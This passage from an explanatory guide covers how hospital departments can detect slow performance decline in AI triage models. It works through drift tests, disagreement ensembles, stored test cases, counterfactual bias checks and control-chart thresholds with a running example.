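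The logit test is sometimes more sensitive than the representation test. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, the researchers changed the representations so that every image's score for a finding rose by the same amount. The logit test detected all four of the larger changes, while the representation test missed all of them. A uniform rise like this matters only to a department with a fixed threshold, so the importance of an alarm depends on how the department uses the scores.

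Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the damage. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the damage from a tenth kind in the other classifier. The table shows the formula's prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average damage, so a value below 1 means the formula was more accurate than that guess.

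| Signal | Error in predicting the rise in Brier score | Error in predicting the loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Average change in logits | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| MMD on representations | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The average change in probabilities was the best predictor of damage to the probabilities, but it was worse than guessing at predicting damage to the ranking. A department that works by capacity should care more about the AUC column, but the results in that column are exploratory. Both classifiers were also mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. The two follow-up classifiers, with AUCs of about 0.77, confirmed that harmless changes can trigger representation alarms.

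The study also found that seven of the 18 outputs, including those for nodules and masses, were effectively constant, so monitoring would have shown them as perfectly stable. A department should check that each output varies at all before treating stability as reassuring.

### Estimating the capture rate from the scores

If a model's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, a department can estimate its capture rate with no labels at all. The scores of all cases add up to the expected number of critical cases, and those above the capacity line add up to the expected number captured:

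estimated capture rate = sum of scores above the line / sum of all scores

Suppose that in the running example, the 1,000 cases above the line have an average score of 0.09 and the 9,000 below it an average of 0.0011. The scores sum to 90 above the line and about 10 below it, so the estimated capture rate is 90%, which is correct. The software update then cuts the scores of 20 critical cases from 0.09 to 0.0011, and 20 harmless cases replace them above the line. The true capture rate falls to 70%, but the estimate falls only to 89.8%, because a clot wrongly scored near zero adds almost nothing to either sum.

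More elaborate methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on new data. Badea and colleagues cite recent work that estimates the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for chest X-rays. They point out that any such method fails if a change causes more errors without changing the model's confidence. It can also raise a false alarm if confidence drops but accuracy doesn't. A department can at least compare its estimates for past months with the capture rates it calculated once the labels arrived. If they differed, there is little reason to trust the current estimate.

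### Training a second model to predict errors

A team can also train a second model to predict how wrong the first one is on each case. Amoukou and colleagues proposed a version that needs labels only at the start. The team trains the second model on past labelled cases and chooses the cutoff for predicted error that catches the most bad predictions while keeping the share of false catches below a limit. It then monitors the share of new cases above the cutoff, using an alarm whose false alarm rate it can control.

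Badea and colleagues rebuilt this method without its continuous alarm. Their two error estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, and the share of cases above the cutoff predicted the rise in Brier score no better than guessing. They don't treat this as evidence against the original method, because a better estimator might have worked.

A good estimator would be hard to build for a triage queue. The department in the running example normally down-ranks 10 critical cases a month, so a year of complete labels contains only 120 examples of the error that matters most. The estimator would also learn only from past kinds of error. If a new scanner made clots look different, the estimator might predict a low error for those images for the same reason the triage model gave them a low score.

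### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models tends to grow when unfamiliar cases arrive, so it can serve as an alarm as well as a way to choose cases for labelling. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called D3M.

D3M replaces the model's last layer with one that learns a range of plausible scores for each case. The software draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range. For each set, it calculates the share of cases in a batch on which the alternative and the main prediction differ, then keeps the largest share:

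φ = max over k of (number of cases where alternative k differs from the main prediction / number of cases in the batch)

Before launch, the team calculates φ for many batches of ordinary cases to learn how much it varies by chance. After launch, a new batch triggers an alarm if its φ is higher than, for example, 90% of those earlier values. This method needs no labels after launch and no access to the original training data.

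Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a known change had made models less accurate. The table shows how often each method detected the change from a batch of only 50 cases, with a target false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
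| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

The disagreement methods did much better than the two distribution tests. Detectron outperformed D3M on two datasets, but it needs the training data and has to train the model further during monitoring. D3M's detection rate on the heart records varied widely between repeated runs, and its average was lower with 20 cases than with 10.

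The researchers also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little accuracy over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, unlike some rival tests. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 did much worse on older patients. D3M detected this, as did every other method.

These results may not carry over to a rare fault in a long queue, because the change in the benchmark datasets affected a large share of the cases. The update in the running example affected 20 cases in 10,000, so a random batch of 50 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. Even if the department used the whole month as one batch, those 20 cases could raise the share of cases in disagreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. D3M also requires a special last layer, which a hospital can't add to a closed commercial product.

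Stanford researchers designed the Ensemble Monitoring Model for such closed products. It runs five separately trained models alongside the commercial one and counts how many agree with it on each scan (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*). In a test on nearly 3,000 scans for bleeding in the brain, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy when the commercial model reported a bleed, regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

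This is a serious limitation for triage, because the critical cases a model misses are among those it classifies as negative. But it matters less if the department uses disagreement to select cases for a monthly review rather than to interrupt radiologists. If the five models disagreed with 80% of the triage model's misses and 3% of its correct negatives, they would flag 8 of the 10 critical cases among the 9,000 ranked low, along with about 270 others. A reviewer would have to read about 35 cases to find each critical one, compared with 900 in a random sample.

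The extra models can be especially informative after an update to the triage model because they stay the same. In the example, the number of critical cases that the review finds would rise from 8 to 24. Problems caused by a new scanner are harder to detect because it can mislead all six models at once. Random reviews are still necessary for this reason and because the ensemble makes mistakes of its own. Fang and colleagues report that these were usually on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds.

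The ensemble also needs its own labelled training data for each use, although the gains from adding data levelled off after about a quarter of the full dataset. Its performance differed by gender, age and race, probably in part because the training data contained too few patients from some groups.

### A simulation at two UK hospital trusts

The federated AI monitoring service (FAMOS) combines several signals that don't require labels. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images at two NHS trusts to simulate live monitoring. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

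At the first site, FAMOS classed 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. About 90% of these had a real quality problem, most often poor patient positioning, so the flags may be useful for fixing bad images. However, the researchers set the cutoff a little above the 90th percentile of the same images, which guaranteed that just under 10% would be flagged, so the count of 78 does not measure drift.

FAMOS also tracked how often each tool reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. It used a control chart that adds up small deviations and is designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. Most findings remained stable, but one tool had three drift signals and the other had one. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, so 80 charts would produce about four false alarms on average. The researchers acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Without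 labels, they couldn't tell whether accuracy had fallen in any of the four cases.

The third signal was how often human readers accepted the AI's results. This rate showed no trend at the first site, but at the second the fitted rate rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. The readers may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Less careful checking would be a problem for a department that takes its labels from radiologists' reports.

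There are no results on unusual images or output drift for the second site because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract them too late. A department that wants to investigate a slow decline needs to keep its monitoring records from one audit to the next.

### Rescoring a fixed set of known cases

A department can test its model by saving a set of past cases with confirmed labels and running them through the live system every week. Since the cases don't change, a conventional classifier should give each one exactly the same score every time. Any difference means the model, its settings or the software that prepares its inputs has changed.

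This test has far less random variation than any comparison between months. The update in the running example down-ranks one in five critical cases. If the department had stored only 20 randomly chosen critical cases, there would be a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) that the update down-ranked at least one of them. A month's random review of 900 low-ranked cases has a 58% chance of detecting the problem.

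The department also needs a stored sample of ordinary cases, perhaps 1,000 from one typical month, to turn scores into places in the queue. It rescores the critical and ordinary cases with the current version of the model and calculates the rank percentile of each critical case.

The choice of cases determines which faults the test can find. If the 20 stored cases were all large clots, the test would miss a fault that affects only small clots. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underrated the urgency of emergencies 23 times. All 23 errors came from nine written cases, so a test set without those nine would have shown no underrated emergencies. In one case, a chatbot underrated a man with severe psychosis who was wandering barefoot on a busy road, because he had no suicide plan and wasn't violent.

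The set should also include cases close to the capacity line, since a case at the top can lose many places without crossing it. It also needs non-critical cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 written cases needed immediate evaluation in the emergency department, so a model that sent everyone there would have been right half the time, even though it would be useless in a real queue.

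A language model that scores several patients in one prompt could give different results when the same patients are listed in a different order. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in document search. It compared five trained models that score several documents in one prompt and were almost equally good at ranking them. When the researchers shuffled the same documents, the sets scoring above a fixed threshold overlapped by only 66% to 84%, depending on the model. Before using a fixed set of cases, a department should therefore score it several times in different orders to learn how much the results vary when nothing else has changed.

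The stored cases should enter the system where real cases do. If staff load them straight into the model, the test skips the steps that route and convert the images and will miss any fault there. Withholding the set from the vendor is also sensible, because training the model on those cases would improve their ranks without necessarily improving the ranks of other cases.

A fixed set of images can't reveal a change in the patients or the scanners, because the images predate the change. If a new scanner makes clots look fainter, the stored clots keep their old scores while new ones are ranked lower. The department can add recent cases every few months, but it should keep the old ones as a separate group so that their scores can be compared over time.

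### Test cases in the live queue

A case's place in the list also depends on that day's other cases, which a stored reference sample doesn't include. A department could insert a test case with a known clot into the real list under an invented patient's name and record when somebody opens it. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. A live test covers the whole process from the model to the staff, including faults in routing.

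Adding test scans to a hospital's reading list could do harm. They take radiologists' time away from real scans, and a convincing clot could send a treatment team to a patient who doesn't exist. The department would have to tell staff that such tests happen, run them when the list is short, and cancel each test case as soon as someone opens it. It would also have to keep the invented patient out of billing and medical records.

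In a safer version, the department scores the test case with the current model and calculates where it would rank among the day's real cases, without showing it to anyone. Suppose a stored test case with a clot normally ranks 950th in a month of 10,000 cases, just above the cutoff at 1,000. If the number of critical cases doubles from 100 to 200, about 80 more cases score higher than the test case, and it drops to about 1,030th, below the cutoff, even though its score hasn't changed.

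The two results together help to identify the cause of a problem, as the table shows for critical test cases.

| What changes | Scores of the test cases | Their places among current cases |
|---|---|---|
| An update lowers every score equally | Fall | Stay the same |
| An update scores small clots too low | Fall for small clots | Fall for small clots |
| Many more critical cases arrive | Stay the same | Fall |
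| A new scanner makes the model score new images too low | Stay the same | Rise |
| A new guideline makes small clots urgent | Stay the same | Stay the same |

The new scanner is the most misleading of these changes, because old clots move up the queue as new ones move down. The new guideline affects neither figure, so the department has to review the test labels whenever it changes its written definition of a critical case.

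### Changing one detail of a record

Changing a patient's age and rescoring the case can reveal age bias, and the same check works for any other detail that shouldn't affect a case's rank. It is most useful for models that read what staff write, because the wording of notes varies by author.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study of language models in emergency departments by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used records from two US academic hospitals to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which patient in each pair was more at risk, and with neutral records all three did well above chance. The researchers then added information such as psychiatric history or frequent emergency visits.

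Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of added patient detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Results differed a lot between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

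The study checks the models against real outcomes, which is a major strength. A psychiatric history may be medically relevant, so a change in ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, but here the model switched its choice away from the patient who did get worse. The evidence on wording is less clear. Stigmatising phrases caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral ones, but one of UT Southwestern's example pairs contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases describe different medical situations, so part of the effect may come from the facts rather than the tone.

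Changing only one detail of a test case is surprisingly difficult. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias, compares Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, with DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms and vital signs. Since the name and gender change together, a difference in assigned urgency could come from either. The audit also uses a third version with no name, age or gender. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) labels the stigmatising phrases in a patient's notes as expressing doubt, expressing blame or maligning the patient, so a tester could remove one type at a time.

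A good test also fixes the list of changes in advance, because someone who tries enough details will find one that seems to matter by chance. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, did this with nine cues in 30 physician-written referral cases. As a further check, a department could add a clinically irrelevant remark, such as the patient's preferred appointment time. If that remark changes the triage result in as many cases as the psychiatric history does, the model is simply unstable.

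Removing a detail from the input is also a useful test, since data feeds sometimes fail. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied emergency triage with missing data and with changed patient populations in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, and found language models more robust than conventional machine learning. For scans, a department can alter the image's brightness or sharpness, as Badea and colleagues did.

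After every update, the department makes the same changes to the records and counts how many critical cases cross the capacity line. To estimate the effect on its own patients, it also needs to know how common the altered detail is among them. Suppose 15 of the department's 100 critical cases a month carry a frequent-visitor note, and the note pushes 10% of those 15 below the line. The note then causes one or two extra down-ranked cases a month. The monthly capture rate varies by more than that by chance alone, so the altered records may be the only way to find the problem before the audit.

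## Setting alert thresholds that catch slow decline

A department has to decide how far a monitoring figure can move before somebody investigates. A tight limit detects a decline early but raises more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and lead staff to ignore alerts. A loose limit allows the model to down-rank more critical cases before anyone investigates. Statisticians measure both false alarms and detection delay with the average run length, the mean time until an alarm, which should be long while the model is stable and short once it gets worse.

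*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the FDA, simulates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. In the simulation, the mean of a performance measure suddenly dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05. One alert limit detected the drop after an average of 26 days and raised a false alarm about every 404 days. A higher limit took 37 days but raised false alarms about a third as often, once every 1,251 days.

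### Three control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time with limits that show how much it should vary by chance. All three charts below use the running example, in which the department has 100 labelled critical cases a month and the model normally down-ranks 10 of them. After an audit, the number of these misses rises by one each month.

The Shewhart chart is the simplest, because it judges each month on its own. With n critical cases and a normal miss rate of p₀, its usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean:

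limit = np₀ + 3√[np₀(1 − p₀)] = 10 + 3 × 3 = 19

This chart is good at catching sudden failures, but it treats each month separately. Six months in a row with 16 misses each would be very unlikely by chance, yet none would exceed the limit.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) remembers earlier months but gives them less and less weight:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is this month's number of misses, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gets. The limit follows from the variance of z, which Lucas and Saccucci give. After the first few months, the limit is 10 + 3 × 3 × √[λ/(2 − λ)], or 13.8 if λ is 0.3.

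The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence that the miss rate has risen from p₀ to a worse rate p₁, chosen in advance. In the log-likelihood version, with p₀ at 10% and p₁ at 15%, the monthly update is

Sₜ = max{0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − xₜ) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]}

Each miss adds 0.405 and each captured case subtracts 0.057, so the total grows in any month with 13 or more misses. The total can't fall below zero, which stops a long good spell from masking a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, set at 5 in this example. That takes 24 misses in one month, 36 over two months, 48 over three or 61 over four.

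| Month after the audit | Misses | EWMA (limit 13.8) | CUSUM (limit 5) | Extra down-ranked cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 21 |
| 7 | 17 | 14.9 | 6.1 | 28 |
| 8 | 18 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 36 |
| 9 | 19 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 45 |
| 10 | 20 | 17.7 | 15.3 | 55 |

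The EWMA crosses its limit in month 6, after 21 extra down-ranked cases. The CUSUM crosses in month 7, after 28, and the Shewhart chart doesn't cross until month 10, after 55. A department that relied on a yearly audit would find the problem after 78 extra cases.

The Shewhart chart performs better than the table suggests, because real counts vary around the expected ones and can exceed 19 early by chance. Allowing for this variation, the Shewhart alarm comes after 7.4 months on average, with about 34 extra cases, and the CUSUM alarm after about 6.4 months, with 25. The charts differ more in how often the alarm comes very late. After nine months, the Shewhart chart has still not raised an alarm in 18% of such declines, compared with about 2% for the CUSUM.

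False alarms are rare with all three charts. In a stable department, 20 or more misses occur in about one month in 500. For the CUSUM, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e⁵ (about 148) months, and probably several hundred, because the total usually jumps well past the limit. For the EWMA settings used here, the statistics software company SAS gives an average of 466 periods before a false alarm, assuming normally distributed figures and counting alarms in both directions.

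Studies disagree about whether the EWMA or the CUSUM is faster. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found the CUSUM quicker for increases of less than ten percentage points, while the Shewhart chart was simplest and did well on large changes. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, a simulation study, found that the EWMA gave significantly earlier feedback than two kinds of CUSUM and was much easier to interpret. The choice between them probably matters less than using a chart that combines past and current results, as both do.

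### What a stricter limit costs

In this example, the CUSUM's false alarm guarantee grows exponentially with the limit, but the delay grows slowly.

| CUSUM limit | Mean time to a false alarm, at least | Month of alarm | Extra down-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 months | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 148 months | 7 | 28 |
| 8 | 2,981 months | 8 | 36 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 8 makes the guarantee 20 times longer and delays the alarm by one month. The added delay is this short because the decline keeps getting steeper. If the miss rate rose to 13% and stayed there, the total would grow by only 0.3 a month on average, and each extra point on the limit would delay the alarm by more than three months.

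*KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, tested the effect of doubling the chart's limit in 48 simulated runs. Runs with a false alarm fell from 11 to 3, while runs in which the chart detected the change fell only from 41 to 38. The median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

The value of p₁ should be the miss rate at which the department would want to act, because a chart tuned to a much larger change misses small ones. Prathapan and colleagues use a general form of CUSUM that subtracts a fixed allowance from each deviation. The allowance is usually half the change the chart is meant to detect. The drop in their simulation was 0.6 standard deviations, and when they set the allowance to a full standard deviation, the chart took 184 days to detect the drop.

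A limit calculated from a formula can also allow more false alarms than intended. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, a CUSUM limit calculated from the variance met its false alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations. In the worst case, the false alarm rate was five times the target. Setting the limit by simulation, with the department's own figures, is safer. Luis and colleagues set each limit in the FAMOS study by simulation, using 5,000 runs for every finding.

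Some charts update after every case instead of once a month. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation*, a paper on surgical outcomes, reports that this speeds detection because nobody has to wait for the end of the period. But the e⁵ guarantee is measured in updates, so on a case-by-case chart it covers only 148 critical cases, or six weeks. The true figure is much longer, but again the department would need a simulation to calculate it.

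### With only 10 critical cases a month

A smaller department with 10 critical cases a month normally misses one. If its miss rate also rises by one percentage point a month, the expected number of misses is only 2.2 a month after a year. The three-sigma limit is 3.85, so the Shewhart alarm goes off at four misses. The expected count doesn't reach four until month 30. Even without any decline, chance produces four or more misses in a month about once every six and a half years.

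The CUSUM with a limit of 5 crosses that limit in month 17, well after the next audit. Lowering the limit to 2 brings the alert forward only to month 12 and reduces the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm to seven months. No chart solves this problem, because a year of data contains only 120 critical cases.

For rare events, *Design use and performance of control charts for improvement* (Benneyan, 2008) recommends charting the number of cases or the time between events instead of a monthly rate. The department could count the captured cases between misses, using each miss as soon as its label arrives. This avoids monthly rates that jump between 0% and 20%, but it adds no information.

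Pooling data across hospitals can help small departments detect a decline sooner. If ten hospitals each have 10 critical cases a month and use the same model version and definition of a critical case, a shared chart of their 100 monthly cases would detect a fault common to all of them in month 7. But a fault at only one hospital would be diluted tenfold. Small departments should therefore rely more on frequent audits and on rescoring stored cases, which can reveal a faulty update however few patients they have.

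### Tests that allow continual checking

Many departments would use an ordinary significance test to compare each month with the baseline. At the 5% level, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 12 independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one, and a year of weekly tests has a 93% chance. Dividing the 5% among 12 tests keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at about 5%, but each test requires stronger evidence to trigger an alert and is more likely to miss a real decline.

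Retesting all the data collected so far also raises the chance of a false alarm, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated data in which nothing had changed. An ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate was reliable when checked once, but when they rechecked it as data came in, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

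Their own test uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a set probability, however often somebody looks. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper bound on the model's error rate in the baseline data, Lₜ is a lower bound on its error rate since monitoring began, and ε is the increase the department will tolerate. If the true increase never exceeds ε, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the department chooses. This guarantee holds even if the incoming data keep drifting.

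For a triage queue, the error rate would be the share of critical cases that the model down-ranks. Suppose the model down-ranked 120 of 1,200 critical cases in the baseline year. The baseline error rate is then 10%, and its upper confidence bound, U, is about 12%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off once the department can be confident that the error rate exceeds 14%.

The tolerance keeps harmless drift from triggering an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on handwritten digits, set an alarm for a ten-point rise in errors, and distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

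The test can be slow to catch a gradual decline because it averages over the whole period since monitoring began. In month 12 of the example, the current miss rate is 22%, but the average since the audit is 16.5%. MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for free software that implements the test, also notes that it typically detects slow drift later than an abrupt change. To reduce this delay, the department can start a new test every month, each covering only the months since it started, and act on the first alarm from any of them. There is then no permanent cap on the chance of a false alarm, but the mean time to one is at least 1/δ months, or 100 months if δ is 1%.

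Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a faster method based on betting. For each new labelled case, the software calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier cases on which the model's prediction was at least as far off. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that they are not:

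Mₜ = Π [1 + εᵢ(pᵢ − 0.5)]

The product runs over all cases so far. Before each case, the gambler chooses εᵢ, which is different from the tolerance above. A value of −1 is a bet on a low p-value, 1 is a bet on a high one, and 0 is no bet. As long as nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. A stake that large is therefore strong evidence of a change.

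WATCH also reweights past cases to resemble the current patients. A shift towards younger patients whom the model handles well would trigger an alarm in the unweighted version, but not in WATCH. A second test uses only the inputs, which helps to identify the cause of an alarm. If both tests raise an alarm, the patients have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the first does, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

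On three public datasets with a harmful change, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803. Both were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favors WATCH, which has the easier task of detecting any change in the pattern of errors, even one that doesn't lower the capture rate. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions that control only the average time between false alarms, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the datasets.

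WATCH would also need adapting for a triage queue, probably by running it on critical cases alone, because 20 misplaced critical cases would hardly affect the p-values if it ran on all 10,000 cases a month. Early versions of the paper left out a condition that the proof requires, but the current version adds it, and the correction doesn't affect the practical method or the experiments.

All these tests need labels and assume the labels are equally complete from month to month. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the approach to settings with few labels.

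*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that hospitals should use only methods with explicit guarantees on their error rates. It proposes one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets at the smallest drop that matters clinically. A triage department needs the second test. The paper's scheme requires a significant data change first, which could delay the alarm, since the software update in the running example hardly changed the overall data.

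### Fast and slow alert windows

A simpler option is to watch two time windows at once, as software teams do to keep online services reliable. They set an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept over a period, and raise an alert if the service is using it up too quickly.

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the job site Indeed uses two alert windows to monitor a model that ranks job candidates. The fast window detects sudden outages and the slow one detects gradual deterioration. Indeed wants at least 99% of scoring requests to produce a usable score over seven days, and the actual figure is about 99.8%. These alerts cover technical failures, not ranking quality. A hospital could use the same alerts, without labels, to detect scans that never get a score.

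Pairing a fast window with a slow one also works for missed critical cases. Suppose the fast window is one month, with an alarm at 20 misses, and the slow window is six months, with an alarm at 83, about three standard deviations above the normal 60. If misses follow the expected path of the slow decline, the six-month total is 81 in month 6 and 87 in month 7, so the slow alarm goes off in month 7, the same month as the CUSUM. If an update suddenly raises monthly misses from 10 to 30, the fast alarm goes off in the first month, when the six-month total is only 80. Staff can check both rules with a spreadsheet, which may make the rules more useful than a slightly better chart that staff don't understand.

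### Many charts at once

A department that also tracks subtypes, sites and patient groups can easily have 20 charts. If each raises a false alarm every 148 months on average, the department gets one about every seven months. To get back to 148 months for the whole department, the guaranteed average time between false alarms on each chart has to be about 20 times longer, so the CUSUM limit has to rise by ln 20, from 5 to 8. In the running example, this delays the overall alarm by one month, and eight more cases are down-ranked before it sounds.

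Even with the higher limit, a subgroup chart can be faster than the overall one. Suppose small clots make up 20 of the 100 critical cases and account for all the extra misses. The small-clot chart then crosses its limit of 8 in month 6, a month before the overall chart crosses its limit of 5. If the decline instead affects every group equally, the small-clot chart doesn't cross until month 13, even with a limit of 5. Subgroup charts are therefore worth running alongside an overall chart when a department has reason to expect a fault in one group.

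Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. At a rate of 10%, about one alarm in ten would be false on average, however many charts there are. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* recommends two methods for this, SAFFRON and e-BH, which can run continually. They suit a large organisation with hundreds of charts, but a department with five will find it easier to raise the limits.

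Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts in the FAMOS study, which is defensible for a screening tool if someone checks each signal, with little effort, before it becomes an alert.

### Seasons and other expected changes

If winter always brings more hard-to-read scans, a chart with one fixed baseline may raise an alarm every year. Four winter months with 15 misses each would bring the CUSUM to 4.9, just below its limit of 5. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests predicting each figure from known sources of variation and charting the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the department expects 13 misses in January and 8 in July, 14 misses would be unremarkable in January but a cause for alarm in July.

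A department needs at least two years of data to learn the seasonal pattern, because one year isn't enough to tell a bad winter from the start of a decline. Until then, it can compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but only as a rough check.

The department also has to be careful about what it adjusts for. Luis and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which is reasonable if older patients simply have more findings. But if the model has started to down-rank older patients, updating the adjustment with recent data would make the fault look normal. Similarly, a chart adjusted for a higher miss rate on the new scanner won't raise an alarm about those misses.

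### The baseline must not follow the drift

Many monitoring tools compare the current month with the last few months. This rolling baseline requires no decision about which period to use, but during a slow decline it worsens along with the model. If the department compares each month's misses with the average of the previous three months, the difference is one in month 1, 1.7 in month 2 and two from month 3 onward. By month 12, the model misses 22 critical cases, more than twice as many as at the start, but the baseline has risen to 20. A difference of two is well within chance variation, so the alarm may never go off.

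A fixed baseline avoids this. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns in poor condition after birth, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) calculated normal rates from four years of data and used them to monitor the fifth, with separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers. Woodall, in a paper on control charts in health care, recommends working in two phases, first checking that past data were stable and estimating the normal rate, and only then starting to monitor.

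A short baseline can badly misestimate the miss rate by chance. With three months of data (300 critical cases), about one department in seven would estimate a miss rate of 12% or more when the true rate is 10%. A CUSUM tuned with that mistaken baseline, to detect a rise from 12% to 18%, crosses its limit in month 9 instead of month 7, after 45 extra down-ranked cases instead of 28. A full year of labelled cases makes such an error much less likely. If a new model doesn't yet have a stable year of data, the department can start with the results of a local test before launch and replace them after the first audit.

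The department sometimes has to reset the baseline, for example after it installs a new model version or widens its definition of a critical case. An unexplained alarm is not a reason to reset it. The department should do so only when it knows what changed, has checked the new performance against labels and has decided that the new level is acceptable.

Even justified resets can add up to a large decline. If the department accepts a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate at each of four updates, the rate climbs from 10% to 18% with no single change looking serious. The department also needs a limit that resets don't change. It can set one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by replacing U + ε with a fixed number, such as a miss rate of 15%.

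### Choosing a threshold

SAS lists three ways to design a CUSUM, based on average run lengths, error probabilities or costs. Run lengths are the most practical for a hospital, because staff can discuss them as a number of months. The following procedure starts from how much harm the department will tolerate.

1. Decide how many extra critical cases the model may down-rank before somebody investigates, and how fast a decline to plan for. Suppose the answer is 30 cases, with misses rising by one a month. The alarm then has to reach staff by month 7, after 28 cases.
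2. Count the labelled critical cases in a normal month, overall and in each group with its own chart, and measure how long labels take to arrive. If labels take a month, staff see month 6's figures only at the end of month 7, so the chart has to cross its limit on the data from month 6.
3. Work out how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If an investigation takes 40 hours and the department can spare 20 hours a year for false alarms, it can accept one every 24 months across all its charts.
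4. Set p₀ from the baseline and p₁ at the miss rate that would call for action, such as 10% and 15%.
5. Calculate the CUSUM limit as ln(months between false alarms × number of charts). With five charts, this is ln(24 × 5) = 4.8.
6. Check whether the limit meets the target from the first step. In this case it doesn't, because the CUSUM has only reached 4.0 in month 6. The alarm would come from month 7's data, which staff see at the end of month 8, after 36 extra cases.
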